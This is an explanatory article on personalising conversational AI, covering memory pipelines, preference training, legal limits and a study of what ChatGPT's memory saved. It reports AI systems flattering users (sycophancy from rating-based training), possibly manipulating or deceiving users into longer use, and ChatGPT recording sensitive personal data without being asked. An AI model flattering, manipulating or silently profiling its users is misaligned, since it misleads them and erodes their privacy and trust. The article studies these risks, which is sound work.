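# Personalised conversational AI: tailoring a model to its user, and testing for manipulation, narrowed information and harm over long use

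## What it means to personalise a conversational AI

Personalisation means changing an AI system's replies based on information it holds or infers about the individual user. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini draw on earlier conversations, a stored description of the user, or data from the user's other accounts. Developers expect this to make answers more useful, but the same information can also make a reply more flattering, more persuasive or narrower than it should be.

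If someone asks "How can I save more money each month?", a chatbot with no information about them will probably suggest a budget, fewer restaurant meals and an automatic transfer to savings on payday. Its answer could differ if it had a few facts about the user. Suppose one user is a young nurse who rents in an expensive city and orders food after most night shifts, and another is a self-employed father of three with a mortgage. The chatbot might give the nurse a short reply proposing a monthly cap on deliveries and a couple of meals to cook before a run of nights. It might give the father a longer reply, advising him to put aside a percentage of every invoice because a fixed monthly transfer would fail in a month when he earns little. Both are still told to spend less and save regularly, but personalisation has changed the length and examples of the replies and, for the father, part of the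 recommendation.

When OpenAI launched a personal finance feature for ChatGPT in 2026, it published a generic reply and a personalised one. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports that both recommended reducing spending and automating savings, and that the personalised reply used the person's location and salary to present that advice. Another of OpenAI's examples included a figure that a generic answer could not have contained. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now wants access to your bank account*, ChatGPT calculated from real transactions that a user could save about $705 a month, and divided the sum among dining, shopping, transport, subscriptions and groceries.

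### How a model produces a reply

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The text that the model starts from is its context: the developer's instructions, any stored facts about the user, the conversation up to that point and the latest message. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models*, express personalisation as one addition to this scheme. For a question q and a body of data C about the user, the system looks for the reply

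y = argmax P(y | q, C),

which is the reply y with the highest probability given the question and the user's data together. (In practice most chatbots sample from the probabilities and do not search for the single likeliest reply, but the dependence on C is the same.) C may hold a profile with age and occupation, past dialogues, documents the user has written, or ratings the user has given.

A turn is one message and its reply, and a session is one continuous conversation made of many turns. Within a session, a chatbot appears to remember what the user told it earlier. Sampson and Bogen (2025) explain in *It's (Getting) Personal* that the software around the model attaches the earlier messages, or a summary of them, to each new message. The model itself does not change during the conversation. A new session starts empty, and the earlier details are gone unless the software saved them and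 puts them back into the context. A chatbot's memory is this saved text. The context also has a maximum length, so details can drop out within a long session.

An experiment at Google DeepMind used a simple form of this mechanism. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. For one group, the model started afresh every day. For the second, the researchers generated a running summary of past sessions at the end of each day and added it to the model's instructions for the next. For the third, the model received the same summary of an intake questionnaire every day.

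Training shapes a model's general manner before any particular user talks to it. Annotators rank several replies to the same prompt. Developers often use these rankings to train a second model, a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate a reply, and then train the language model further to write replies with high predicted ratings. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that the annotators' judgements therefore guide what the model learns to value, although a project manager or paying client often decides which values the annotators should apply. They also regard it as well established that such training can increase sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise where the case calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

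If a model learns in training to flatter every user, its flattery is not personalisation. In *Concepts in AI Governance*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, Berrick and Gray (2025) call such human-like traits "personality" and treat them separately. One of their examples is Anthropic's May 2025 instruction to Claude Opus 4, applied to all users, never to begin a reply by calling the user's question good, great or fascinating. An evaluator who finds that a personalised assistant flatters people therefore has to check whether the same model also flatters users it has no information about.

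### Style, content and stance

Developers can tailor the style, content and stance of a reply. Style covers tone, length, vocabulary and layout. Content is the choice of facts, examples and options. Stance is the opinion or judgement that the reply supports. The reply to the nurse was short (style) and dealt with food deliveries (content). The system would also be tailoring its stance if she asked whether she spends too much on eating out and it assured her that she doesn't because it had a note that she dislikes criticism.

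*PersonaFactory* (2026) contains a prompt that tries to vary style alone. It has settings for style features such as register, structure, density, warmth, jargon, certainty and emoji. Its fixed content rules require the model to keep every fact, step and number the answer needs, and never to invent facts or sources to fit the style. When instructions conflict, the user's explicit requests about format, length, tone or language come first, then the content rules together with correctness and safety, and then the assigned style. Style and content are not completely separate in this prompt, because it treats certainty as a style setting, and "this will work" and "this may work" give the reader different information.

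Rahman and colleagues tested part of whether the distinction matters for what people decide. They asked 240 participants to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the participant's first choice, so nobody received a tailored stance. For half the participants, the AI matched its manner of speaking to their personality. For an independently assigned half, it framed its arguments around their demographic details and values. Framing the arguments this way raised the share of participants who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Matching the manner had no reliable effect on rankings. One conversation about three comparable stocks cannot show that tailored style is harmless over months of use, but the results give developers a reason to test tailored content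 separately, even where the advice itself stays the same.

Tailoring stance is the most contested of the three. Ziems and colleagues place personalisation under "steerable pluralism", in which developers let the situation steer a model towards a particular perspective, and contrast it with replies that set out every reasonable view. The case for steering is that people's values differ, so a model with a single set of values imposes them on users who don't share them. However, a model steered towards each user's values may reinforce beliefs that it should challenge. Whether steering is appropriate largely depends on the question. A user's low tolerance for risk is a good reason to recommend one savings plan over another, but it doesn't justify telling that user that a failing fund is sound.

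### What the user chooses and what the system infers

A user can ask for short answers on a settings page, or the system can infer from the user's behaviour that short answers are welcome. Sampson and Bogen distinguish where the data comes from (the user provides it or the system infers it) from who starts the tailoring (the user or the platform). A user may provide the data without starting the tailoring, as when a platform decides by itself to use an occupation the user mentioned in passing. *PersonaFactory* includes a prompt that has a model choose a response style based partly on how technical and fluent the user's first message is. The user has not chosen a style in this case, but an explicit request still overrides the model's guess.

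The argument for inference is old. Rich (1979) argued in *User Modeling via Stereotypes* that a system would need to ask too many questions to learn everything useful about a person, and that people describe themselves unreliably anyway. Her program Grundy, which recommended novels, asked for a few words of self-description and filled in the rest from stereotypes, which were bundles of traits that tend to occur together, each with a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. In the session she printed, a man named John Greene typed words including "humorous", "jewish" and "eccentric". The program inferred a taste for fast plots and a dislike of romance from his first name, and liberal politics and an interest in religion from "jewish". It then offered him a novel about a young woman who almost becomes a nun, which he declined. The program went through its reasons one at a time, found that he had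 no interest in the relationship of man to God, and corrected its record.

That repair depended on the program showing its assumptions and on the user answering. A chatbot that infers traits silently gives the user no chance to correct it, and its guesses can be just as crude. Berrick and Gray mention a system that assumes a person is poor because of the region where they live.

Behaviour can mislead even when the system reads it correctly. Ziems and colleagues describe a learner who keeps asking for direct answers. A system that follows this behaviour will supply them, whereas one that aims to help the learner learn would offer hints. Economists call the preferences people show through behaviour "revealed" and those they express "stated". Neither should automatically take priority, since people also outgrow the goals and settings they once chose.

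### From recommenders to assistants with memory

Grundy was an early book recommender, and Rich tested it on 23 people. With the user model switched on, users thought 102 of 141 suggestions looked good (72%), against 54 of 114 (47%) when the program picked books at random. The comparison favours the user model because the random condition also chose at random which features of each book to describe, so the difference reflects better descriptions as well as better selection. Users were also judging the descriptions, not books they had read. Grundy saved what it had learned about each user to a file at the end of a session and loaded the file when that user came back, which is broadly how chatbot memory works today.

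In the 1990s recommender systems began to rely on other people's tastes. MovieLens, which researchers at the University of Minnesota created in 1997, predicted how a person would rate a film from the ratings of people with similar preferences, a method called collaborative filtering. Google introduced personalised search as a test in 2004 and in December 2009 extended it to people who had not signed in, using up to 180 days of searches linked to their browser. Google's *Some thoughts on personalization* (2011) defines personalisation as "the context of you" and gives the example of an apple farmer, who will see more results about the fruit and fewer about the computers. Services of this kind prompted worries about "filter bubbles", in which people see only what suits them.

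Work on chatbots began with the character of the chatbot rather than that of the user. The best-known early program, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966), followed hand-written rules. Neural chatbots of the 2010s learned from many speakers at once and had no consistent personality. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) addressed this with 1,155 short personas written by crowdworkers, with sentences such as "I am a vegetarian" and "I like swimming". Other crowdworkers played these characters in 10,907 conversations, and models trained on these conversations were more engaging than models trained on film subtitles or Twitter. Such a persona mainly describes the chatbot. The study also let its models use the other speaker's profile, which is closer to what personalisation means now.

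Zhang and colleagues listed the lack of long-term memory among the faults of existing chatbots. Xu, Szlam and Weston addressed this in *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (2021). They collected human conversations that ran over several sessions and found that models able to summarise and recall past sessions outperformed the standard designs. By mid-2025 Meta, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft were advertising assistants that draw on a user's history or saved facts.

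### What dialogue adds

People tell a chatbot more than they tell a search engine, because a conversation invites explanation and a search query is only a few words long. Akbulut and colleagues relate this to what psychologists call "openers", people whose attentiveness leads others to confide in them, and suggest that a responsive, agreeable chatbot can have the same effect. Whatever users disclose can then be used to tailor the chatbot further.

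Unlike a list of recommended films, a chatbot can also respond to objections. Rahman and colleagues observe that it can elaborate, compare alternatives and restate its position. They cite research in which such exchanges helped people judge when to rely on advice, and other research in which people relied on an AI that was wrong.

Each reply enters the context of the next one and influences what the user types in response, so an early wrong guess can persist. Rich noticed this in Grundy. The program gave early inferences no formal priority, but they determined its later questions and observations, and so ended up with more weight than later inferences. Search engines had a partial safeguard. Google explained in 2011 that it almost always returned a list because its best guess was sometimes wrong; a search for "smx" might concern a marketing conference, a motocross club, an airport or a submarine.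 A chatbot usually writes a single answer, so the user sees fewer alternatives when its guess about them is wrong.

Advocates claim mostly practical benefits. ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), from a US technology think tank, describes personalisation as recognition and continuity, and holds that consumers generally prefer systems that don't make them repeat themselves. Kirk, Hale and Vidgen (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, add that users can find information more easily and in a form that suits them, and that more people gain a say in how models behave. The drawbacks include the loss of privacy that comes with storing personal data, as well as problems with the replies. A system may bring up irrelevant personal details, or agree with a user whom it should correct. It may manipulate users by hiding its purpose or exploiting a weakness, rather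 than persuade them with reasons they can examine. It may leave out options and views that the user would have found useful. Answers may get worse as a conversation grows longer, and over weeks of use some people may come to depend on the system.

Personalisation does not cause all of these. Long conversations can degrade a model's answers even when it holds no user profile, training on ratings can make a model agree too readily, and users may grow attached through habit. Akbulut and colleagues found in a five-day experiment that repeated exposure did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the AI seemed to people, although the personalised groups differed in how they sought advice and shared information. The researchers could easily have credited all of those changes to personalisation if they had not included a group whose model started afresh each morning.

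## Deciding what to tailor and where to stop

Before collecting any facts about users, a developer has to decide which parts of a reply may differ from person to person and which must stay the same. That decision determines how much information about users the system needs. An assistant that adapts only the length and difficulty of its answers can work from two settings, whereas one that adapts its opinions has to learn or infer what each user believes.

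### Benefits and the risks that come with them

In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues listed what users and society might gain or lose from language models that adapt to individuals. ChatGPT had no memory at the time, so they drew on earlier catalogues of AI harms, research on training with human feedback, and experience with recommender systems and social media. They revised the list in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024), which pairs most benefits with a related risk.

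| Who is affected | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| User | Efficiency: fewer prompts to reach a result | Effort: unpaid work in giving feedback |
| User | Usefulness: answers that fit the person's needs | Dependency: over-reliance and excessive use |
| User | Respect for values: replies that suit different beliefs | Bias reinforcement: existing views come back confirmed |
| User | Autonomy: more control over the model's behaviour | Profiling: the system puts people in categories without their consent |
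| User | Companionship: a feeling of being understood | Anthropomorphism: treating the system as human, confiding in it, growing attached |
| User | | Loss of privacy |
| Society | Inclusion: better service for disabled people and dialect speakers | Unequal access to the technology |
| Society | Diversity: no single culture's norms as the default | Polarisation |
| Society | Participation: more people shape how models behave | Malicious use, such as fraud and targeted propaganda |
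| Society | Higher productivity | Job losses |
| Society | | Environmental costs |

Some of these pairs describe two results of one mechanism. People who find an assistant useful enough to consult about everything will also consult it when it is wrong, and a sympathetic conversation encourages them to disclose more than they meant to. Other pairs, such as public participation and fraud, are more loosely connected.

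The risks also depend on how a system personalises. Kirk and colleagues expect more profiling and greater loss of privacy when a system infers traits silently. They expect explicit ratings to narrow what a user sees, because people can rate only the replies they have been shown. They did not rank the risks by likelihood or severity, so a developer has to do that for its own product. Privacy would rank near the top for a health assistant and much lower for one that suggests recipes.

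### Who sets the limits

The 2023 preprint also proposed dividing responsibility among the law, companies and users. The law rules out some outputs altogether, such as terrorist material and threats of violence, and the model's provider has to block them. Within the law, the provider or a company building an application on the model can add its own restrictions and requirements, such as presenting several viewpoints whenever someone asks whether cannabis should be legal. Users decide the rest. Nobody can loosen a limit set above them, so if the provider forbids bomb-making advice, neither the application's developer nor the user can allow it.

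The 2024 article recasts the same idea as nested zones. The law sets the outer boundary, each company sets its own boundary inside it, and users can adapt the model freely within the company's boundary. Kirk and colleagues would let users adjust reading complexity and style because this helps the user and poses little risk to others. Political stance is harder to place. One company might let users move a model to the far left or far right, while another might allow only centrist positions.

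The scheme specifies whose decision prevails, but not what a developer should decide. Kirk and colleagues acknowledged that they had no full set of principles for assigning restrictions to levels. They also pointed out that anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an openly released model without a company's restrictions. Because a widely used model's limits carry over to every application built on it, a few providers still decide much for everyone else.

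Later researchers have kept the layered structure. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the boundary and uses personal preferences to choose among the replies within it. Such a boundary can allow very different answers to the same question. In one of the survey's examples, the model answers a question about what happens after death by describing the end of brain activity to one user and offering another the Christian promise of eternal life. Both replies might comfort the person who receives them, but the word "honesty" alone does not settle whether both are honest. That depends on whether the model presents the Christian answer as the user's faith or as fact.

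### The case against a single average

Training on averaged ratings gives a small group a lot of influence. Kirk and colleagues found that projects using human feedback typically relied on fewer than 100 crowdworkers, mostly in the United States, and that in one case five contractors supplied half the data. They called this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". The workers followed guidelines that a few developers wrote. When asked what a wedding looks like, a model from that period put Western customs first.

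A larger and more varied group of annotators would help, but Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that averaging would still fail minorities. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. A common kind of reward model gives each reply a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

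To match a 60% preference, the reward model must score the direct answer about 0.41 higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Further training then pushes the language model towards directness for everyone, including the 40% who dislike it. The reward model would learn the same gap if every annotator were close to indifferent and picked the direct answer six times out of ten, so it cannot distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from a division between two groups.

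Guan and colleagues describe an individual alternative. The system rates a reply on several qualities, and each user has a weight between −1 and 1 for each quality. The user's score for the reply is the sum of the ratings multiplied by the weights:

R^u(y | c) = p^u · r(y | c),

where p^u is the list of user u's weights and r(y | c) is the list of ratings for reply y in context c. Take a reply rated 0.8 for technical detail and 0.3 for warmth. A user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would score it 0.75, and a user with weights of −0.5 and 0.8 would score it −0.16. Most research assumes that these weights stay the same in every context, although the same person may want precision about a contract and warmth about a bereavement.

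Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. That holds only if the system judges each user's preference correctly. If 60 of 100 users prefer direct answers and 40 do not, a model that is direct with everyone suits 60 of them. A personalised model that guesses each user's preference correctly 70% of the time suits 70, but 18 of the original 60 now get the wrong kind of answer. A system can avoid most of these losses by keeping the default until it has good evidence about a user, or by asking.

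### The case against detailed user models

The main objection to individual tailoring is that a developer can use the information for other purposes. A system that has learned which arguments persuade someone and what frightens them can use both to sell them a product or win their vote. Gârbacea accepts this, and adds that a system might gradually shift people's preferences towards whatever suits its owner and then be presented as serving those preferences. She also accepts that users could become isolated from one another if each received a different account of events, and that a system may keep people's values from changing. Someone who asked for career-first advice at 25 may want something else after having a child, but if the assistant keeps giving career-first advice, they have little occasion to notice the change.

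She replies to the worry about manipulation that making everyone use a system built for the majority is "also a form of manipulation", one that makes people more alike. She cites research in which extensive use of language models raised the number of essays taking a neutral position on contested questions by nearly 70%. This does not show that averaged training caused the increase, since help with writing might make opinions more neutral however the developer trained the model. But it does show that a uniform model can influence its users' views.

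A default that reflects American manners may be unfair to many users, but it isn't manipulative unless it hides its purpose or exploits a weakness. A developer can train a uniform model to flatter people or conceal advertising, but the fault then lies in the training, not the uniformity. Uniform replies are also easier to scrutinise, because journalists and researchers can put the same question to the model and criticise the answer in public, whereas a message written around one person's fears may have only one reader.

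Even if uniformity were manipulative, individual profiles could still be unsafe. The argument is a reason to make developers justify a uniform default as well as a tailored one. It does not establish that the risks of tailoring are "manageable", as Gârbacea maintains, because the effect on manipulation of the safeguards she proposes (readable user profiles, independent audits, adversarial testing) still has to be measured. Developers also have more options than she suggests. In the 60/40 example, a switch between direct and cautious answers would satisfy both groups without any psychological profile.

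Her answers to the other objections vary in strength. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, since developers can put a few saved facts into the context, and one system she cites serves thousands of small user-specific add-ons to a model from a single graphics processor. She answers the claim that most people are satisfied with current models by saying that they have never tried a better alternative. This is a fair warning about satisfaction surveys, but it applies equally to people who have used only a personalised assistant.

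The objection that preferences change is harder for her to answer. She concludes that systems need more sophisticated models of people, which track stable traits and passing moods separately. Such models might well fit users better, but they would also hold more of the information that makes manipulation possible, so her answer to this objection strengthens the earlier one.

To keep standards shared, Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which a system may vary its style and emphasis but must remain accurate and safe for every user. This is reasonable in principle, but it makes auditing more laborious, because an auditor has to put the same question to the system under many different profiles and check that each answer keeps the facts and warnings. To prevent isolation, she would also require each user to see a range of views. Somebody must then decide which views to include, and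 that gives the developer back some of the power over norms that personalisation was supposed to spread more widely.

Together, these arguments support tailoring how an assistant explains things and letting it use relevant facts. They give much weaker support to inferring what people believe and adjusting the assistant's opinions to match.

### Legal limits in December 2026

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain uses of AI. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and authorities have to assess each case individually. Two of the bans matter most for personalised assistants.

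The ban on manipulation covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the technique must have the aim or the effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Remembering that someone prefers short answers clearly does not meet these conditions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate. A developer therefore cannot rely on good intentions if training for longer conversations has taught a model to deceive people into staying.

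The ban on exploiting vulnerability covers weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with similar conditions about distorted behaviour and harm. Loneliness and grief are not on that list, although an assistant with months of someone's conversations could detect either. A developer that used them to mislead people might still breach the ban on manipulation. It is unclear how strictly authorities will interpret these provisions. The bans became enforceable on 2 August 2025, and about a year after they began to apply, a Future of Privacy Forum review found no announced enforcement action.

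EU data-protection law applies well before anyone is harmed. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), using software to evaluate someone's health, interests or behaviour from their personal data is profiling. The developer needs a legal basis for it and has to inform users, who can ask to see their data and in many cases object to its use. Health data have stricter rules, and a commercial assistant will usually need explicit consent to use them. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, which would matter if an assistant's profiles were used to decide who could buy insurance.

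California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22601* defines these, broadly, as systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The operator must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* confirms in its summary of existing law. The operator must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22602* sets out additional duties, in force since 1 January 2026, towards users the operator knows to be minors. These duties include a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit content.

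None of these SB 243 duties limits what a chatbot may remember about a user or how far it may adapt. A later California law does, but its main duties do not apply until 1 July 2027. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026 with OpenAI's support. It is called Adam's Law, after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators will have to turn off memory across conversations by default for users under 16, and only a parent will be able to turn it on. For 16- and 17-year-olds, operators may leave memory on by default if they have effective controls, such as ones that stop the chatbot from using memory to return to risky topics. For everyone under 18, operators will also have to take reasonable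 measures against disproportionate flattery. They may not use a child's personal information from a chat to target advertising, but they may show age-appropriate advertisements based on an interest in goods or services that the child expresses during the session.

Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's separate duties towards known minors. Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after signing, so the three-hour reminders may lapse six months before the new protections begin. Developers could keep the reminders running in the meantime.

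These laws give the state a larger role than it had in the scheme proposed by Kirk and colleagues, whose examples of legal limits were mostly kinds of illegal content. The European bans and Adam's Law also regulate how a system treats its user, even when everything it writes would be legal to publish in a book.

### A worked example: a health assistant

In a hypothetical case, a European clinic offers an assistant to adults with high blood pressure. One user, a 58-year-old bus driver who smokes and works rotating shifts, has told the assistant that long medical explanations frighten him. The clinic must decide whether the assistant should tailor reading level, reminders, risk estimates and moral advice.

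The clinic's assistant should tailor the reading level to the patient, and he should be able to change the setting himself. Plainer language helps him and harms nobody else, as long as it keeps the essential content. A short answer about painkillers can leave out how the kidneys handle salt, but it must still warn him that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. The clinic can check this by asking the assistant for the same advice at every reading level and comparing the warnings.

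Reminders should follow his shifts, because a message at eight in the morning is useless to someone who went to bed at six. He should choose whether to receive them and whether the name of his medicine appears on a locked screen. The prescription sets how often he takes the tablets, and the assistant should not send extra messages to bring him back to the app. If he ignores a week of reminders, it can ask whether the time is wrong.

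Risk estimates need more care because a good estimate is personal. It should reflect a user's age, smoking and blood pressure, but not his fear of bad news. Suppose a standard calculator puts his chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years at 18%. The assistant can say "about 18 in 100 people like you" and go straight on to what would lower the figure, but it must not call the risk small to calm him down. A tester can check this by deleting the assistant's note about his fear and asking again. The wording may change, but the estimate should still be 18%.

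This case also shows a weakness in Gârbacea's rule for what to personalise. She would allow tailoring where the effects fall mainly on the user, and keep factual accuracy and safety information the same for everyone. A falsely reassuring estimate would mainly harm the driver himself, so the first part of her rule might permit it. Accuracy therefore has to be a separate requirement, which means using the same method for every patient even though the resulting estimates will differ.

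How far an assistant should tailor moral advice depends on who bears the consequences. The driver may ask whether to take a drug that would lower his risk but leave him tired every evening. If he has said that evenings with his grandchildren matter more to him than a small reduction in risk, the assistant can take that into account and help him explain it to his doctor. It should not guess his priorities from his religion or nationality. Suppose instead that he fainted at home last week and asks whether he can keep quiet about it at work, because he needs the overtime. The assistant can take his worry about money seriously and suggest that he ask about sick pay. It should still tell him, as it would any other driver, not to drive until a doctor has cleared him, because his passengers share the risk.

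## Recording what the system knows about a user

An assistant needs a record of a person to adapt its answers to them from one week to the next. Memory systems typically build and use this record by selecting what to save from a conversation, writing it down, storing it, retrieving it when it seems relevant and inserting it into the context of a new session.

### One remark through the pipeline

Suppose a woman asks an assistant, "My son can't eat gluten. What can I cook for us tonight?" The system first has to decide whether any of this will matter again. The son's gluten restriction probably will, but the fact that she is cooking tonight will not. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes some systems that make this decision at every turn and others that wait until the session ends.

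Next, a model writes the fact down. It may add a note, such as "The user's son cannot eat gluten", or revise a running summary of the user. Neither the note nor the summary can record whether the boy has coeliac disease or is trying a two-week diet, because the user did not say.

The software then stores the text, perhaps with a date and a link to the conversation. If it will search by meaning, it also stores an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes from the text. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists.

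Three weeks later the woman asks for packed-lunch ideas for a school trip. The software computes an embedding q for her question and compares it with the embedding m of each note, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|).

The result is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers without readable meanings. This invented example uses three numbers, which stand for food, children and office work.

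| Text | Food | Children | Office work | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question: packed lunch for a school trip | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | |
| Note: the user's son cannot eat gluten | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Note: the user keeps a bakery's accounts | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Note: the user likes bullet points | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each list has a length of 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products. For the first note it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Only that note passes a cut-off of 0.7. The software adds it to the context with her question, and the model can suggest a rice salad when it might otherwise have suggested sandwiches.

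### Profile, notes or whole conversations

Her preference for bullet points also applies to the lunch question, but the note scores zero because its subject is different. Preferences like this belong in a fixed profile that the software inserts every time. Pulipaka and colleagues report that many deployed assistants insert all their memories this way. This avoids the risk of a search missing a fact, but the model also has to process irrelevant facts, such as those about the bakery.

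If the system retrieves only related notes, the record can grow well beyond what fits in the context. Liu and colleagues point out that retrieval can still bring in irrelevant material and takes more computing than a summary, though a summary loses detail. Retrieval can also miss a note that matters because its subject differs from that of the question. The gluten note, for example, might score low for a question about where to hold the boy's birthday party, even though the venue will be serving cake.

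A system can also search whole past chats. These contain the woman's own words, so the model can check that the remark was about her son. But the search may also bring back other things she said that evening, and it finds nothing if she has deleted the chat. For most assistants, a reasonable compromise is to keep a short profile of lasting instructions and retrieve everything else.

### ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in late 2026

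ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes that the model wrote during conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a replacement in June 2026, in which a background process reads across many chats and keeps a broader summary up to date. For example, after a user's July trip to Singapore, the summary should change from "is going" to "went". According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall in OpenAI's tests rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, so the new system still fails about a quarter of the tests in which time has passed.

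ChatGPT can also draw on custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Its personal finance feature adds bank data. OpenAI previewed this feature for US Pro subscribers in May 2026 and extended it to Plus subscribers in June. Users link their accounts through the company Plaid, and ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). It cannot see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts. If a user mentions a loan they still owe their parents, ChatGPT can save this as a "financial memory" for later conversations about money.

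By contrast, once Claude has used linked financial accounts in a chat, it should save nothing from that chat to memory and should not search it later, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. In other chats, Claude saves notes by topic during the conversation, and memory is on by default for individual accounts. Subscribers can also ask Claude to search their past conversations, and it then links to the originals.

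By default, Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of what users may want to opt in to saving, so the note about the boy's diet might never be saved. Claude does not save some information, including criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks.

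Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes how users can enter facts for Gemini to remember. In January 2026 Google added Personal Intelligence, which can draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes using it in a tyre shop, where Gemini suggested tyres based on his family's road trips and read his number plate from a photograph. Connecting these apps is optional, and the setting is off by default. Connecting them gives the assistant material that the user did not write for it, including emails from other people.

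### What ChatGPT saved unasked

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined what ChatGPT's older, note-based system had recorded. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their data from OpenAI under the GDPR's right of access and donated it. The files mark each memory update, so the researchers could trace it to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 entries for 65 of the 80 users.

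Users had explicitly asked for only 84 of these entries (4%). ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that". This method would have missed requests such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", but such requests would have to be very common to overturn the result.

OpenAI's model GPT-4o classified the entries and found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of them and specially protected data, such as information about health or religion, in 7%. More than half of participants (54%) had at least one entry containing specially protected data. OpenAI had stated in its documentation that it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless asked. The 28% figure is rough, since GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators 74% of the time on average. It is probably also too low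 as a legal estimate, because the GDPR counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data, which would cover most entries in a named account.

According to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), OpenAI has since removed some of its wording about user agency. It now warns users that sensitive information they share can appear in memory.

GPT-4o also found psychological information, broadly defined, in 52% of entries. Nearly three-quarters of these recorded a desire, which included ordinary preferences and goals, and 14% recorded an emotion. One entry described a fear of failure in career decisions, and another noted that the user had not known what a Gantt chart was.

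The study describes 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users had said. This figure measures word overlap with both the user's messages and earlier memories, so a wrong memory could make a later one look well supported. The overlap was 47% when memories were compared only with the message that triggered them. In a separate, more informative check, GPT-4o rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The weakly supported and unsupported memories amount to about three for each person with a memory record, although some may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see.

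### How records go wrong

Many errors in a user's record were true when the system noted them. A note that someone is in Singapore is correct until they fly home, but the assistant may still recommend takeaways there afterwards. Notes may also contradict each other if the system adds a new one without removing the old. Dating each note helps, but a date doesn't show whether the user ended a two-week diet on time.

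A passing mood can become a lasting description in the same way. Dash and colleagues quote an entry saying that a user had been feeling lonely at times despite having friends and family. The words "at times" keep it accurate, but a later summary could easily shorten it to "is lonely". A system can also record an inference from a request as fact. When one participant asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana, which is likely but not certain.

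Other records describe the wrong person. Woodward warns that Gemini may infer from hundreds of photographs of a parent at a golf course that the parent loves golf, when it is the son who plays. The gluten note could be attached to the wrong person too if a summary dropped "son". Such mistakes are more likely when two people share an account.

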